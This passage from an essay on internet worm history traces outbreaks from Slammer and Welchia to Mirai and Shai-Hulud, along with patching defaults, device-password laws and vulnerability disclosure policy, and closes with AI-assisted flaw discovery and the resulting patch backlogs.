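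These results are, if anything, optimistic. The simulations assume that somebody can recognize a new worm correctly, and they ignore the harm from blocking the wrong traffic. Slammer was unusually easy to block because it used a channel few people needed. If it had used the same channel as ordinary web traffic, the filters might have done more harm than the worm. The filters would also have required 100 network companies to agree in advance to let a machine block their customers' traffic within minutes.

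### Welchia, a worm meant to repair machines

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was spreading through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about a month before. Someone tried to automate the repair by releasing a second worm, Welchia, which spread through the same flaw. According to *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* (Naraine, 2003), Welchia deleted Blaster, then tried to download Microsoft's patch, install it and restart the machine. It also used another flaw, so it could enter computers that already had the patch.

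Welchia did harm mainly through its search for new machines. Before attacking an address, it sent a short message to see whether a computer would answer. Thousands of copies doing this at once swamped the internal networks of large organisations, which made it harder for their staff to clean up after Blaster.

Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services nearly stopped on 50,000 US Navy computers. The Navy had been testing the patch for weeks, because earlier patches had caused problems, and was about to install it. Its antivirus software already recognized Blaster, but no update for Welchia was available until thousands of machines had the worm. Captain Chris Christopher, a deputy director of the network, said of erring on the side of caution, "Usually, it rewards you; sometimes it penalizes you." Internet News' *Welchia Hits State Department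 Computers* reports that the worm also slowed communications at the State Department in September.

Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers who had measured Slammer, wrote on the Bugtraq mailing list that the Navy's trouble was the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. But one badly designed worm does not prove that every such worm would flood a network. The stronger objection is the lack of consent. Reaper had removed Creeper only from machines whose operators had agreed to the experiment, whereas Welchia's author decided when strangers would patch and restart their computers, although some of them were delaying for good reasons.

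In *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* (Van Dussen, 2004), a network operator who had tracked the worm since August estimated that people had cleaned only 20 to 30 percent of the infected machines by the end of the year. Welchia apparently removed itself from the rest when they were restarted in January. This is one operator's estimate, but it suggests that most owners either did not know about the worm or did not bother to remove it.

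### Witty, March 2004

If nobody can stop a fast worm or safely send another one after it, owners have to install patches before it arrives, and they may have little time to do so. The Witty worm exploited a flaw in firewalls and other security products from Internet Security Systems. The company announced the flaw and released corrected versions on 18 March 2004, and the worm began to spread the next evening.

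Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimated that the worm infected at most 12,000 computers and had reached most of its targets after 45 minutes. Having so few targets should have protected them, because a random search rarely finds one. But 110 computers were infected after ten seconds, far too many for a worm starting from a single machine. The attacker must have prepared a list of targets or already controlled some of them. Growing from one infected computer to 12,000 takes between 13 and 14 doublings, and starting with 110 skips almost 7 of them.

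Witty repeatedly overwrote random parts of the hard disk. After twelve hours, half of the infected computers had stopped transmitting. Shannon and Moore believed this was mainly because the worm had crashed them. Witty was the first widespread internet worm to destroy data on purpose. Fifteen years earlier, GAO's experts had worried that a version of the Morris worm might do the same.

| Worm | Time between patch and outbreak | Known victims | Speed |
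|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 23 days | 359,000 | Under 14 hours |
| Slammer | About six months | At least 75,000 | Over 90 percent in 10 minutes |
| Witty | One day | About 12,000 | Most in 45 minutes |

Shannon and Moore concluded that "the patch model for Internet security has failed spectacularly." Witty's victims had done about as much as anyone could expect of ordinary users by buying security software, and the worm came in through that software. Shannon and Moore wanted software makers to prevent flaws, and networks to have protection that did not depend on users.

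Even conscientious owners had almost no chance against Witty. An organisation that tested patches as carefully as the Navy did could not have been ready in a day. Code Red and Slammer were different, because patches that would have protected against them had been available for weeks or months. Many owners had not installed them, contrary to the old belief that owners repair their own machines.

### What people could still do

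After Slammer, nobody could count on stopping a fast worm during an outbreak, as programmers had at least partly done in 1988. People could still help before and after an outbreak. Code Red's copies were programmed to stop spreading on the 20th of the month and flood the White House website with traffic. SpaceDaily reports that the attack failed because the site's webmaster learned of the plan and changed the site's numeric address.

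Under its timetable, Code Red would also start spreading again on 1 August. A message in a network operators' discussion, *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*, predicted 100,000 to 300,000 infected machines within a few hours. By midnight on 1 August, CAIDA had seen about 275,000 infected addresses. The forecast was accurate and news coverage was heavy, but owners had been slow to patch their machines. Each day from 24 July, Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 randomly chosen addresses from the July outbreak. The share with the patch rose by about 1.5 percent a day until the end of the month. It jumped from 32 to 64 percent only after the worm returned.

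Many owners probably did not know that the warnings applied to them. The number of infected machines rose at about 8 a.m. local time each day and fell when people went home, which is not how real web servers behave. Moore and colleagues suspected that these were office computers running a web server without their users' knowledge, a problem with default settings that Microsoft later tried to fix. Some of the networks with the most infected machines belonged to Microsoft.

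Cleaning up after a worm could take months, so slower measures could still help. *Internet Quarantines* (Schneier, 2010) discusses a proposal by Scott Charney of Microsoft that internet providers should isolate infected computers, then clean and update them before reconnecting them. That would have been far too slow to stop Slammer, but it might have helped with the machines that stayed infected with Welchia until January.

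WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, is a partial exception to the rule that people respond too late. In 2017 Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, activated a kill switch that stopped the encryption but left the worm spreading. He could do this only because the worm's code contained the switch. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), part of a current dispute over the speed of AI attacks, Hutchins writes that the worm reached at least 3 million computers but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand.

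A year after the Witty outbreak, *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005) used recorded traffic to show that the worm had specifically targeted a US military base, and to identify the address from which the attacker had released it. Code Red, Slammer, Welchia and Witty all entered through the kind of programming mistake that had let the Morris worm in through finger. Programmers already knew about this kind of mistake, but Spafford wrote in 2003 that they had produced hundreds of such flaws in the fifteen years since the Morris worm.

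## Safer default settings and what they left open, 2002 to 2025

Warnings had done little for many of the people whose computers Code Red infected. A safer default protects such people without requiring them to do anything, which is also why the default permissions of AI agents matter. In 2004 Microsoft made automatic patching the default in Windows XP, and the share of up-to-date users reportedly rose from 5 to 90 percent. Halstead and Righetti (2026) give these figures second-hand in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, and the 90 percent may be too high. In January 2009 the security firm Qualys estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked an urgent patch more than two months old, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). Even 70 percent would be far more than the share of Code Red's victims that had the patch before the worm returned,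 which was one third.

### From trusted hosts to Service Pack 2

In 1995, Tatu Ylönen of Helsinki University of Technology wrote SSH to replace the old remote login programs, after someone had collected passwords as they crossed the university's network. Under the trusted-host arrangement, a computer relied on another machine to identify users and admitted them without checking for itself. With SSH, each computer proves its identity with a calculation that requires its secret key. The two machines then encrypt everything they send, and users must still give a password or prove that they hold a personal key.

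As administrators switched to SSH, they turned off the older services, which closed the route the Morris worm had used to move between trusted hosts. But many users kept the convenience of logging in without typing a password by storing personal keys on their machines without password protection. An intruder who took over such a machine could use the keys to log in elsewhere.

Suppliers also began to deliver systems with fewer services running. The designers of Unix had mostly chosen ease of use, but in the 1990s OpenBSD, a free descendant of Berkeley Unix, made running fewer services a selling point. Microsoft followed after Code Red. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates sent all employees a memo telling them to put fixing security problems ahead of adding features when they had to choose. Microsoft stopped work on new Windows features for about two months while its programmers took training and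 reviewed old code. Its next server system, Windows Server 2003, came without the web server installed, so owners who did not need a web server no longer ran one by accident.

The memo could not change software that customers already had. Slammer arrived a year after the memo, and Blaster seven months after Slammer. Windows XP included a firewall, which blocks connections from outside unless the user has started or allowed them, but Microsoft shipped it switched off. Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004, switched it on.

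The update also limited what a stranger could learn or do. Redmond Channel Partner's *XP SP2* (2004) reported that when an administrator's tool queried an ordinary XP machine for its running services, it got a full list, but a machine with Service Pack 2 returned "Access Denied". On processors that supported it, which were few in 2004, the update also marked parts of memory as data, so that the processor would not run instructions placed there. This made it harder to exploit the kind of mistake that had let the Morris worm in through finger.

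A safe default can still contain a mistake. If someone shared files or a printer, the new firewall let other computers on the "local network" connect. Depending on the internet provider, "local" could mean the entire internet for some customers, especially those with dial-up connections. Microsoft later corrected this in an update, according to IT World Canada's *Microsoft fixes ‘critical’ XP firewall issue*.

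### Did the new defaults end the great Windows worms?

The timing suggests that they did. Halstead and Righetti use a list of 17 major worms compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. Thirteen date from 1999 to 2004, ending with Sasser a few months before Service Pack 2, and only four came later. The list is imperfect because it includes only outbreaks that some public source blamed for more than $800 million in damage, and leaves out Blaster. Halstead and Righetti distrust the damage figures but think the decline is real.

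But the firewall cannot explain most of that decline. Nine of the 13 early outbreaks spread only by email, like ILOVEYOU, and a firewall that refuses incoming connections does not stop a user from opening an attachment. Halstead and Righetti attribute the decline of email worms to filtering. Microsoft introduced a filter in 2003 and reported the next year that the filter caught more than 90 percent of unwanted mail. The evidence for Service Pack 2's effect is therefore limited to the other four outbreaks (Code Red, Nimda, Slammer and Sasser), whose worms could enter a computer without the user doing anything.

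Even for these, other things changed at the same time. A home router lets several computers share one internet address, and it normally discards incoming messages that none of them requested. A 2008 eWeek column, *Are We Ready for the Windows Server Worm?*, argued that firewalls, including home routers, had made "the real difference", rather than patching. Households bought routers in the same years that Service Pack 2 spread, and both block the same traffic, so a count of infections cannot show which prevented more of them.

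A flaw that Microsoft patched in August 2005 allows a fairer comparison. Within days, the Zotob worm was using it to attack Windows 2000. Microsoft Security Response Center's *new security advisory posted* (2005) reported no attacks on Windows XP, and computers with Service Pack 2 were safe from the flaw even without the patch. But XP machines without Service Pack 2 were nearly as safe, because an attacker usually had to log in first. The exception was a home computer that shared files in a particular way, had no firewall, did not belong to a company network and lacked the patch. The login requirement seems to have protected more XP machines from this flaw than the firewall did.

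Another explanation is that criminals no longer wanted outbreaks that drew attention. Someone who makes money from other people's computers, for example by sending spam, wants the computers to keep working and their owners to notice nothing. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Backdoor Trojans significant and tangible threat to Windows users* summarised a Microsoft study of 5.7 million computers that the company's removal tool had cleaned. On 62 percent of them, the tool had removed a program that let an outsider take control. Such programs were therefore common on infected computers, but the people behind them may still have used worms, which are a good way to take over many computers.

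Halstead and Righetti think that less skilled attackers lost the ability to write major worms. They cite a study by other researchers in which the average effort behind a piece of malicious software rose from about one month of one person's work in 2000 to about ten in 2018, though some of that effort may have gone into extra features. They also point to 2017, when someone published attack tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. Two major worms used the tools within two months, after more than eight years in which no new worm had met the list's criteria. If attackers had only lost interest, the leak should have made little difference. But Halstead and Righetti attribute the two worms to North Korea and Russia, so the episode is better evidence about governments than about the amateurs of 2001.

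Automatic patching was itself a change of default, so it is less of a rival explanation than it seems. The evidence suggests that several new defaults together made it much harder for a worm to enter a Windows computer directly from the internet, and that filtering did more against the email outbreaks. Nobody has worked out how much each contributed. Each fix removed trust in only one place, and later worms mostly used trust that remained elsewhere.

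### Conficker

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released a patch outside its usual monthly schedule. Microsoft (2008) warned that someone could use the flaw to write a worm, and added that standard firewall settings could help protect against it. The worm, Conficker, appeared four weeks later. In *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran explain that a computer with its firewall on was still vulnerable if it shared files or printers. Computers that installed updates automatically were safe. The researchers had not seen such a dominant worm outbreak since Sasser.

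Accounts of how well the first version spread differ but are compatible. Batchelder, Bawany and colleagues (2012) write in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report Volume 12* that it spread poorly because so many computers already had the patch, while the Rendon Group describes a rapid spread. Porras and colleagues recorded more than 1.5 million infected addresses by the end of December, and estimated in early February 2009 that fewer than a million computers were still active with the first version and fewer than 3 million with the second. Hundreds of millions of computers had received the patch, so a million infections was a small share of the total, but it was enough for a very large botnet, a group of infected computers that one person can command.

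The second version, released in late December, could also infect patched computers. It copied itself to USB drives and used Autorun, a Windows feature that started programs from a drive when someone plugged it in. It also guessed passwords, as the Morris worm had twenty years earlier, trying more than 240 common ones on folders that computers shared within an organisation. Microsoft (2012) found that many companies had struggled for years to get rid of Conficker because they used passwords as simple as "admin" or "12345".

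Silicon Republic's *92pc of Conficker infections down to stolen passwords* (2012) reports Microsoft's finding that 92 percent of infections came through weak or stolen passwords and 8 percent through flaws that already had a patch. Batchelder and colleagues inferred the method of infection from traces the worm left on computers that ran Microsoft's security software and whose owners had agreed to share data. Those computers were probably better patched than most. The figure helps explain why Conficker lasted inside companies, but it is weak evidence of how the worm first spread in 2008.

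Computers infected with the Conficker worm looked for instructions at 250 new domain names every day. The worm calculated the names from the date, so its author could work them out in advance and needed to register only one. To keep the author out, defenders had to register or block all 250. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group to do this. A later version raised the number to 50,000 a day, spread over more than 100 national and general top-level domains, and the group had less than three weeks to prepare. It mostly succeeded, though the author still updated nearly a million machines.

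The Rendon Group reviewed this effort for the US government and interviewed 15 members. The members considered their greatest success to be stopping the author from controlling the botnet, and their greatest failure to be not cleaning the infected computers. Members also corrected the draft, so their admission of failure is more convincing than their claim of success. They complained that they had relied on personal contacts to alert the government and wanted an official channel, a complaint that would have been familiar in 1988.

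Conficker's creators abandoned it, but the infections remained. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million infected machines still trying to reach the blocked domain names after six years. Several countries had opened national centres that helped internet providers warn customers and clean their computers. The paper compared 62 countries and found that these centres had no visible effect on the speed of the clean-up. A country's level of technical development and its use of unlicensed software explained much more. Owners of counterfeit copies of Windows often could not get the patch.

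Conficker was an imperfect test of the centres, because Germany's opened in 2010, after much of the country's response to the worm, and some providers may have decided that a botnet nobody controlled was not worth calling customers about. But the infected computers could still do harm, since some also had newer infections. Asghari and colleagues found that owners seemed to be cleaning their machines even more slowly than people were replacing Windows XP computers.

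### Factory passwords and Mirai

By 2016 millions of cameras, video recorders and home routers were connected to the internet, and many had the same weakness as the computers Stoll's intruder had entered thirty years earlier. They accepted remote logins from anyone who knew the factory password, which was often the same for every unit of a model. Mirai, a worm that appeared on 1 August 2016, carried a list of 62 pairs of usernames and passwords and tried ten of them at random on each device it found accepting logins. Some of these devices encrypted their logins with SSH, but this did not keep out an attacker who knew the password.

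In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked the outbreak for seven months by monitoring a block of 4.7 million mostly unused internet addresses. Mirai's messages were easy to recognise because of an unusual feature. The researchers counted the devices active at the start of each hour, which avoided much of the double counting that changing addresses had caused with Code Red.

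Researchers recorded 834 devices infected with Mirai in the first minute, about 11,000 after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. They put the initial doubling time at about 75 minutes, slower than Code Red's. This figure can describe only part of the first day, because growing from 11,000 to 64,500 takes about two and a half doublings, or little more than three hours at that rate. Mirai spread slowly partly because it had to guess each device's login. If all 62 logins on its list were equally likely, ten tries on a device that used one of them would succeed only about 16 percent of the time. The infected devices were also weak, and most of them searched for new victims at an estimated rate of less than 250 bytes a second, roughly one six-thousandth of Slammer's.

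Mirai did not need to spread quickly, because hardly anyone was going to change the passwords. The number of infected devices settled at 200,000 to 300,000 in September. Mirai's operators used the devices to flood other computers with traffic, and overwhelmed the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs. In October an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, made Amazon, Netflix and Twitter hard to reach. The attacker may have been aiming at Sony's PlayStation network, which also used Dyn.

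Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the factory password in place, so another copy could infect it again. Many devices had no screen to show their owners a warning, and the makers had no list of who owned them. Infections were concentrated in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, while most victims of the attacks were in the United States.

Mirai's creators published its code at the end of September, and others soon wrote their own versions. One version used a flaw in the system through which internet providers manage customers' routers, and the number of infections rose briefly to 600,000 in late November. Deutsche Telekom repaired its customers' routers fairly quickly because it could update them automatically. By late February 2017, about 100,000 infected devices remained. One Colombian provider's share had fallen by 98.5 percent, so Antonakakis and colleagues thought some providers had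 taken action themselves.

The three men behind the original version of Mirai pleaded guilty to breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law under which Morris was convicted. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* reports that factory passwords are still a problem, and that Mirai traffic was the third most common type of network-level flooding attack in early 2025.

### Laws about default passwords

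Antonakakis and colleagues wanted devices to come with random passwords, refuse outside connections by default and update themselves. Customers had little reason to pay for these protections, since the floods of traffic from infected devices mostly hit other people. Legislators began to require some of these measures.

| | California | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Connected-device law, signed in 2018 | Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 | Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024 |
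| In force | 1 January 2020 | 29 April 2024 | Most duties from 11 December 2027 |
| Main duty | "Reasonable" security features | No universal default passwords | Secure default settings and security updates |
| Penalty | State and local government lawyers can sue | Up to £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue | Up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover |

A device that people can log in to from outside the local network meets California's standard if each unit has its own password or makes users set a new one before first use. Buyers cannot sue under that law. The British rules also make manufacturers say how long they will provide security updates, but do not set a minimum period. The EU law covers software as well as devices, generally requires at least five years of updates, and makes automatic installation the default where practical.

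A unique password for each device would have defeated Mirai's original password list, but not the version that attacked routers through a software flaw. Of the three laws, only the EU's addresses such flaws, by requiring updates. None of the three removes old cameras already in use, and the countries with the most infections were outside all three jurisdictions. A manufacturer that sells one model worldwide may still find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere.

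It is too early to judge the EU law, because its main requirements do not yet apply. The effects of the other two laws are hard to measure. Mirai traffic in early 2025 is weak evidence, since it could come from devices sold before the laws or in other countries. A proper test would compare how many units still accept a shared password among models sold before and after each law.

### File sharing, trusted updates and publishing rights

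WannaCry, which began to spread on 12 May 2017, used one of the leaked NSA tools to exploit a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Firewalls usually blocked outside access to file sharing, but computers inside an organisation needed it to work together, so one infected machine could reach many others. WannaCry is partly an exception to the pattern of worms moving on to new kinds of trust, because any owner who had installed the patch was safe from that flaw. MalwareTech gives estimates that it reached up to 16 million computers, and notes that it still tries to break into newly connected servers.

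Six weeks later, attackers sent out the NotPetya worm through updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used to file taxes. They had broken into the company that made the program. Customers who followed the standard advice to install updates promptly were among the first victims. Checking that an update really comes from its maker does not help when the attackers are inside the maker's own systems.

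Once inside an organisation, NotPetya spread with the leaked NSA tools and with passwords it collected from infected machines. The passwords let it enter computers that had the patch. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at about $10 billion, compared with about $1 billion for WannaCry, though they stress that these figures are rough. They consider NotPetya a Russian attack aimed mainly at Ukraine, but it also hit companies elsewhere, including in Russia. Automatic updates remain a good default, since worms have infected far more computers through missing patches than through malicious ones. However, automatic updates also make every customer depend on the supplier's security.

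In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud used a similar kind of trust among programmers. Most modern programs include many small packages of code written by other people, and JavaScript programmers usually get theirs from a public registry called npm. When a developer or a company's automated build system installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for passwords and access keys. If it found a developer's key for publishing on npm, it added itself to the developer's other packages and published them as new versions.

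Like ANIMAL fifty years earlier, Shai-Hulud copied itself using its victims' legitimate permissions. The registry could confirm that each new version was published with a valid key, but not that the developer had meant to publish it. npm also ran packages' installation scripts by default without asking, which helped the worm. GitHub, which owns the registry, removed more than 500 infected packages and announced that publishing keys would expire sooner. A new version of the worm was spreading in November, before all the new limits had taken effect.

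## Who is told about a flaw, and when, 1988 to 2026

Someone who finds a flaw in software must decide whom to tell. The maker must know about the flaw to repair it, and owners must know that they are at risk, but any announcement that reaches thousands of owners also reaches attackers. In November 1988 the people who had fought the Morris worm faced this choice over the worm's code.

### The decompiled worm

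At the Baltimore meeting of 8 November, attendees agreed not to release their reconstructions of the worm's source code. They thought the code used too many little-known techniques and would give other attackers a framework for a new worm. Spafford, who could not attend, considered the decision well meant but only a delaying tactic. By 8 December he knew of at least eleven reconstructed versions. He was sure that at least ten times as many existed or were in progress, because copies of the worm were widespread and many people had the skill to reverse-engineer one.

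He also thought that administrators and manufacturers had good reason to want the code, to be sure they had closed every hole the worm used. Yet he left almost all of it out of his report. He described how each part of the worm behaved and printed repairs for sendmail and finger, in a form that would take considerable effort to turn into a new worm. He cited the state of the internet's "immune system", since many machines still lacked the patches.

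Spafford was separating two kinds of information, what an owner needs to protect a machine and what an attacker needs to break into one. Most later disclosure policies aim to do the same. The separation is never complete, because a careful reader can tell from a repair where the flaw was.

### Closed lists, CERT and Bugtraq

After the worm, administrators exchanged details of flaws on private mailing lists that admitted only people the organisers had checked. The best known, Zardoz, was an obvious target because its archive described unfixed flaws, and Australian hackers copied it. CERT took reports in confidence and passed them to the software's maker. It usually published an advisory only when a fix existed, and said little about how the flaw worked. It set no deadline for makers, so a flaw could stay secret and unfixed for as long as the maker liked.

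Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list, in November 1993 as a reaction to this. Its members practised full disclosure, which means publishing the details of a flaw to everyone immediately. They often included a working program that exploited the flaw.

Those who wanted flaws published had good arguments. Private warnings about sendmail's test feature had achieved nothing before the Morris worm used it. As long as only the finder and the maker know about a flaw, the maker can put off an expensive repair without consequence. Publication embarrasses a maker that delays, and it lets owners test their own machines, switch off a dangerous service, and check whether the maker's patch works. After Microsoft dismissed a reported flaw as theoretical, the L0pht, a group of hackers in Boston, replied by promising in its motto to make the theoretical practical.

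Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, made the best-known case against publishing step-by-step instructions and ready-made attack programs in his October 2001 essay "It's Time to End Information Anarchy". Code Red and several other worms had just struck, and he believed the people who wrote them had used such material. He had no objection to telling people that a flaw existed. But an administrator does not need to know how a flaw works to install a patch, he wrote, any more than someone with a headache needs to know how to cause one before taking an aspirin. He also argued that publication was supposed to frighten owners into patching, and that the worms showed it had failed to do so.

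The slow patching after Code Red had shown that Culp was right about computer owners. But the strongest argument for full disclosure was that it pressed software makers to fix their flaws, and Culp worked for one of them, Microsoft. Gates's memo on security came three months after Culp's essay. Public embarrassment probably contributed to it, though the worms had embarrassed Microsoft more than any posting on Bugtraq had.

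### Forty-five days, then ninety

CERT had already moved towards the critics' position. In October 2000 it announced that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not the maker had a patch. This gave makers time to write one, but they could no longer count on a flaw staying secret if they did nothing. The policy was a form of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and the public after a repair or a deadline.

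Project Zero, a team Google set up in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, gave makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch. Microsoft objected that this put customers at risk for the sake of a rule, and Google added a grace period of up to 14 days. Since 2021 Project Zero has also waited another 30 days before publishing details if the maker meets the deadline, so that users have time to install the patch. In 2025 it started announcing, within about a week of each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would fall, without saying what the flaw was, so that companies that use the product in their own know to expect a patch.

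The international standard for coordinated disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147, also dates from 2014. It describes how makers should receive reports and publish advisories but sets no deadline in days. From 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to warn a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their products.

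Google reported that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws Project Zero sent them in 2021, down from about 80 days in 2018. The drop fits the idea that deadlines work, but Google had no comparison group of makers without a deadline. Most of these makers were also large companies, and each received a manageable number of reports from a team it could not ignore.

### How makers and owners respond

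Ashish Arora and colleagues looked for such a comparison in records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq by then. They estimated that once a flaw became public, the software's maker was about two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. They could not randomly choose which flaws were published and which were kept secret, though, and people who find a very dangerous flaw may be more inclined to report it privately.

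Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) shows how much this matters. In the group's data for 2001 to 2003, makers took longer to patch publicly disclosed flaws. The blog suggests that makers patched the most dangerous flaws first, and that finders had mostly kept those private. After allowing for severity, it concludes that makers took 35 percent longer to patch privately reported flaws, about 90 percent longer for mild flaws and only 13 percent for severe ones. These figures deserve little weight, because the blog itself calls the model's fit very poor and the printed results appear to point the other way. The coefficient for private reporting is positive, which in this type of model normally means that patches come sooner, so the blog either misread its results or mislabelled the variable.

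The evidence about owners is better. On 30 July 2002 the developers of OpenSSL, free software that encrypts web traffic, announced a flaw that let attackers take over a web server, and released repairs the same day. In *Security holes... Who cares?*, Rescorla (2003) regularly tested 891 servers, found through a search engine, by sending each a harmless message that only an unrepaired server would accept. Administrators repaired 16 percent of the servers within a day, but fewer than a third within two weeks. After three weeks they had almost stopped making repairs. When the Slapper worm appeared on 13 September, 45 days after the announcement, nearly 60 percent of the servers were still vulnerable.

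The worm set off a second round of repairs, which slowed in the same way as the first. Rescorla projected that about 32 percent of the servers would remain vulnerable. So roughly a third of the administrators acted on the announcement, another third waited for an attack, and the rest did nothing.

The study gives some support to both sides. Most servers remained open to attack after a public announcement, as Culp would have expected. But many people who had ignored a warning responded to proof of danger, although the proof was a real worm rather than a program posted to a mailing list. Rescorla concluded that finders should publish the full details within a month or not at all, because almost everyone who is going to patch has done so by then. Rescorla also recommended giving makers time to prepare a repair, because publishing without one mainly hurts the diligent owners who would have installed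 it straight away.

Little evidence supported the claim that owners can use a flaw's details to protect themselves before a patch arrives. Changing one setting would have closed the hole with hardly any side effects, but no more than ten servers ever seemed to have changed it. Poor communication may have been partly responsible, since more than 90 percent of suppliers' advisories did not mention that the flaw depended on that setting.

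Haste also caused problems, because the first repair gave attackers a new way to crash a server, and the developers needed until 9 August to release a version that worked properly. At the end of the study, 14 percent of the servers still had the first repaired version and 19 percent had the later one.

How quickly a server was repaired depended heavily on who ran it. After 27 days, 71 percent of the servers in groups of one to four were still vulnerable, compared with only 15 percent of the 69 servers run by one large hosting company. Professional administrators who could repair many machines at once did much of what automatic updates later did for Windows users.

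Rescorla warned against drawing firm conclusions from one flaw. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, a later analysis of 473 exploited flaws found that publishing attack code before a patch gave criminals a head start and did not make companies hurry. Because the sample included only exploited flaws, it could not show how many others makers had quietly fixed for fear of publication.

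### Whether finding flaws uses them up

All of this assumes that finding and repairing flaws makes software safer. If a program has an almost endless supply of flaws, each discovery helps attackers break into machines whose owners are slow to install the repair, and leaves the program about as weak as before. Rescorla could not rule this out in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, because the available data were consistent with people finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years.

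Ozment and Schechter replied in *Milk or Wine* with a study of OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They traced 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and used the project's records to work out when each was introduced, which Rescorla's data had not allowed. Of these, 87 were already in the version the study started from. Reports of such old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using their best-fitting statistical model, they estimated that 67.6 percent of the old flaws had been found, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

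So the supply did shrink, but slowly. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of the old flaws, even in a system whose developers were looking for them. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of the Firefox browser. They concluded that both became more secure with age, although newer programmers did not necessarily write safer code.

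Neither study could measure how hard people were looking, as Ozment and Schechter acknowledged. Reports may fall because few flaws are left, or because the remaining ones are too hard for the people searching. AI models have since made the second explanation look more important. In 2026 Mozilla found 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser with an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview, and fixed them. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Some of the flaws may have been introduced recently, but a browser that had seemed to be getting safer for years clearly still had many that people had missed.

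### Reports in bulk

Long before AI models could find flaws reliably, they could write convincing reports of flaws that did not exist. The volunteers who maintain curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, had paid rewards, known as bug bounties, for genuine reports since 2019. Bug bounties had helped persuade people who found flaws to tell the maker first. But they also gave people a reason to send in whatever an AI model produced, in case some of it was right. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, ended the rewards in January 2026 because sorting through worthless reports was wearing the volunteers out.

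Genuine reports can be a burden as well. In June 2025 the volunteer who maintained libxml2, a component of many commercial products, said he would no longer keep reported flaws secret until a deadline and would treat them like any other bug. He did not think unpaid people should work to timetables that suited wealthy companies. The 45-day and 90-day rules were written for makers that ignored reports, and they fit badly when the maker is a single volunteer.

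In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing because it expected the number of genuine reports to rise sharply soon. Its model Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave early access to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. The partners could then repair their products before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity. By October, verified flaws of all severities totaled at least 129,000, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic was by then also vetting more security teams and giving them access to models with reduced safeguards.

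Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated as serious. Independent security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of those. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as serious, so the model was much better at finding real flaws than at judging their severity. One of the flaws, in a widely used encryption library called wolfSSL that has a reputation for security, would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website.

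Under its policy, Anthropic normally publishes a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the policy is meant to anticipate the pace and scale of AI tools. But in May some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly, because they could not design patches fast enough. Others asked to receive reports before anyone had checked them. By then Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws, and another 827 were confirmed but not yet reported.

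The table compares two sets of figures for open-source projects from Anthropic's public dashboard, one that Openwall (2026) quoted in May and one that Anthropic (2026) gave in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6 percent | 12 percent |

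In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers had repaired flaws without announcing it, and the volume of reports was adding to the load on an already overloaded system. The first reason no longer explains much, because by November every report made before 22 May was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for the 1,596 flaws in those reports, about 60 percent of the flaws would still have had no known patch.

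Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The real backlog is smaller, because some patches go uncounted and some reports do not need a patch. But patching would still lag far behind reporting unless unannounced patches outnumbered the known ones several times.

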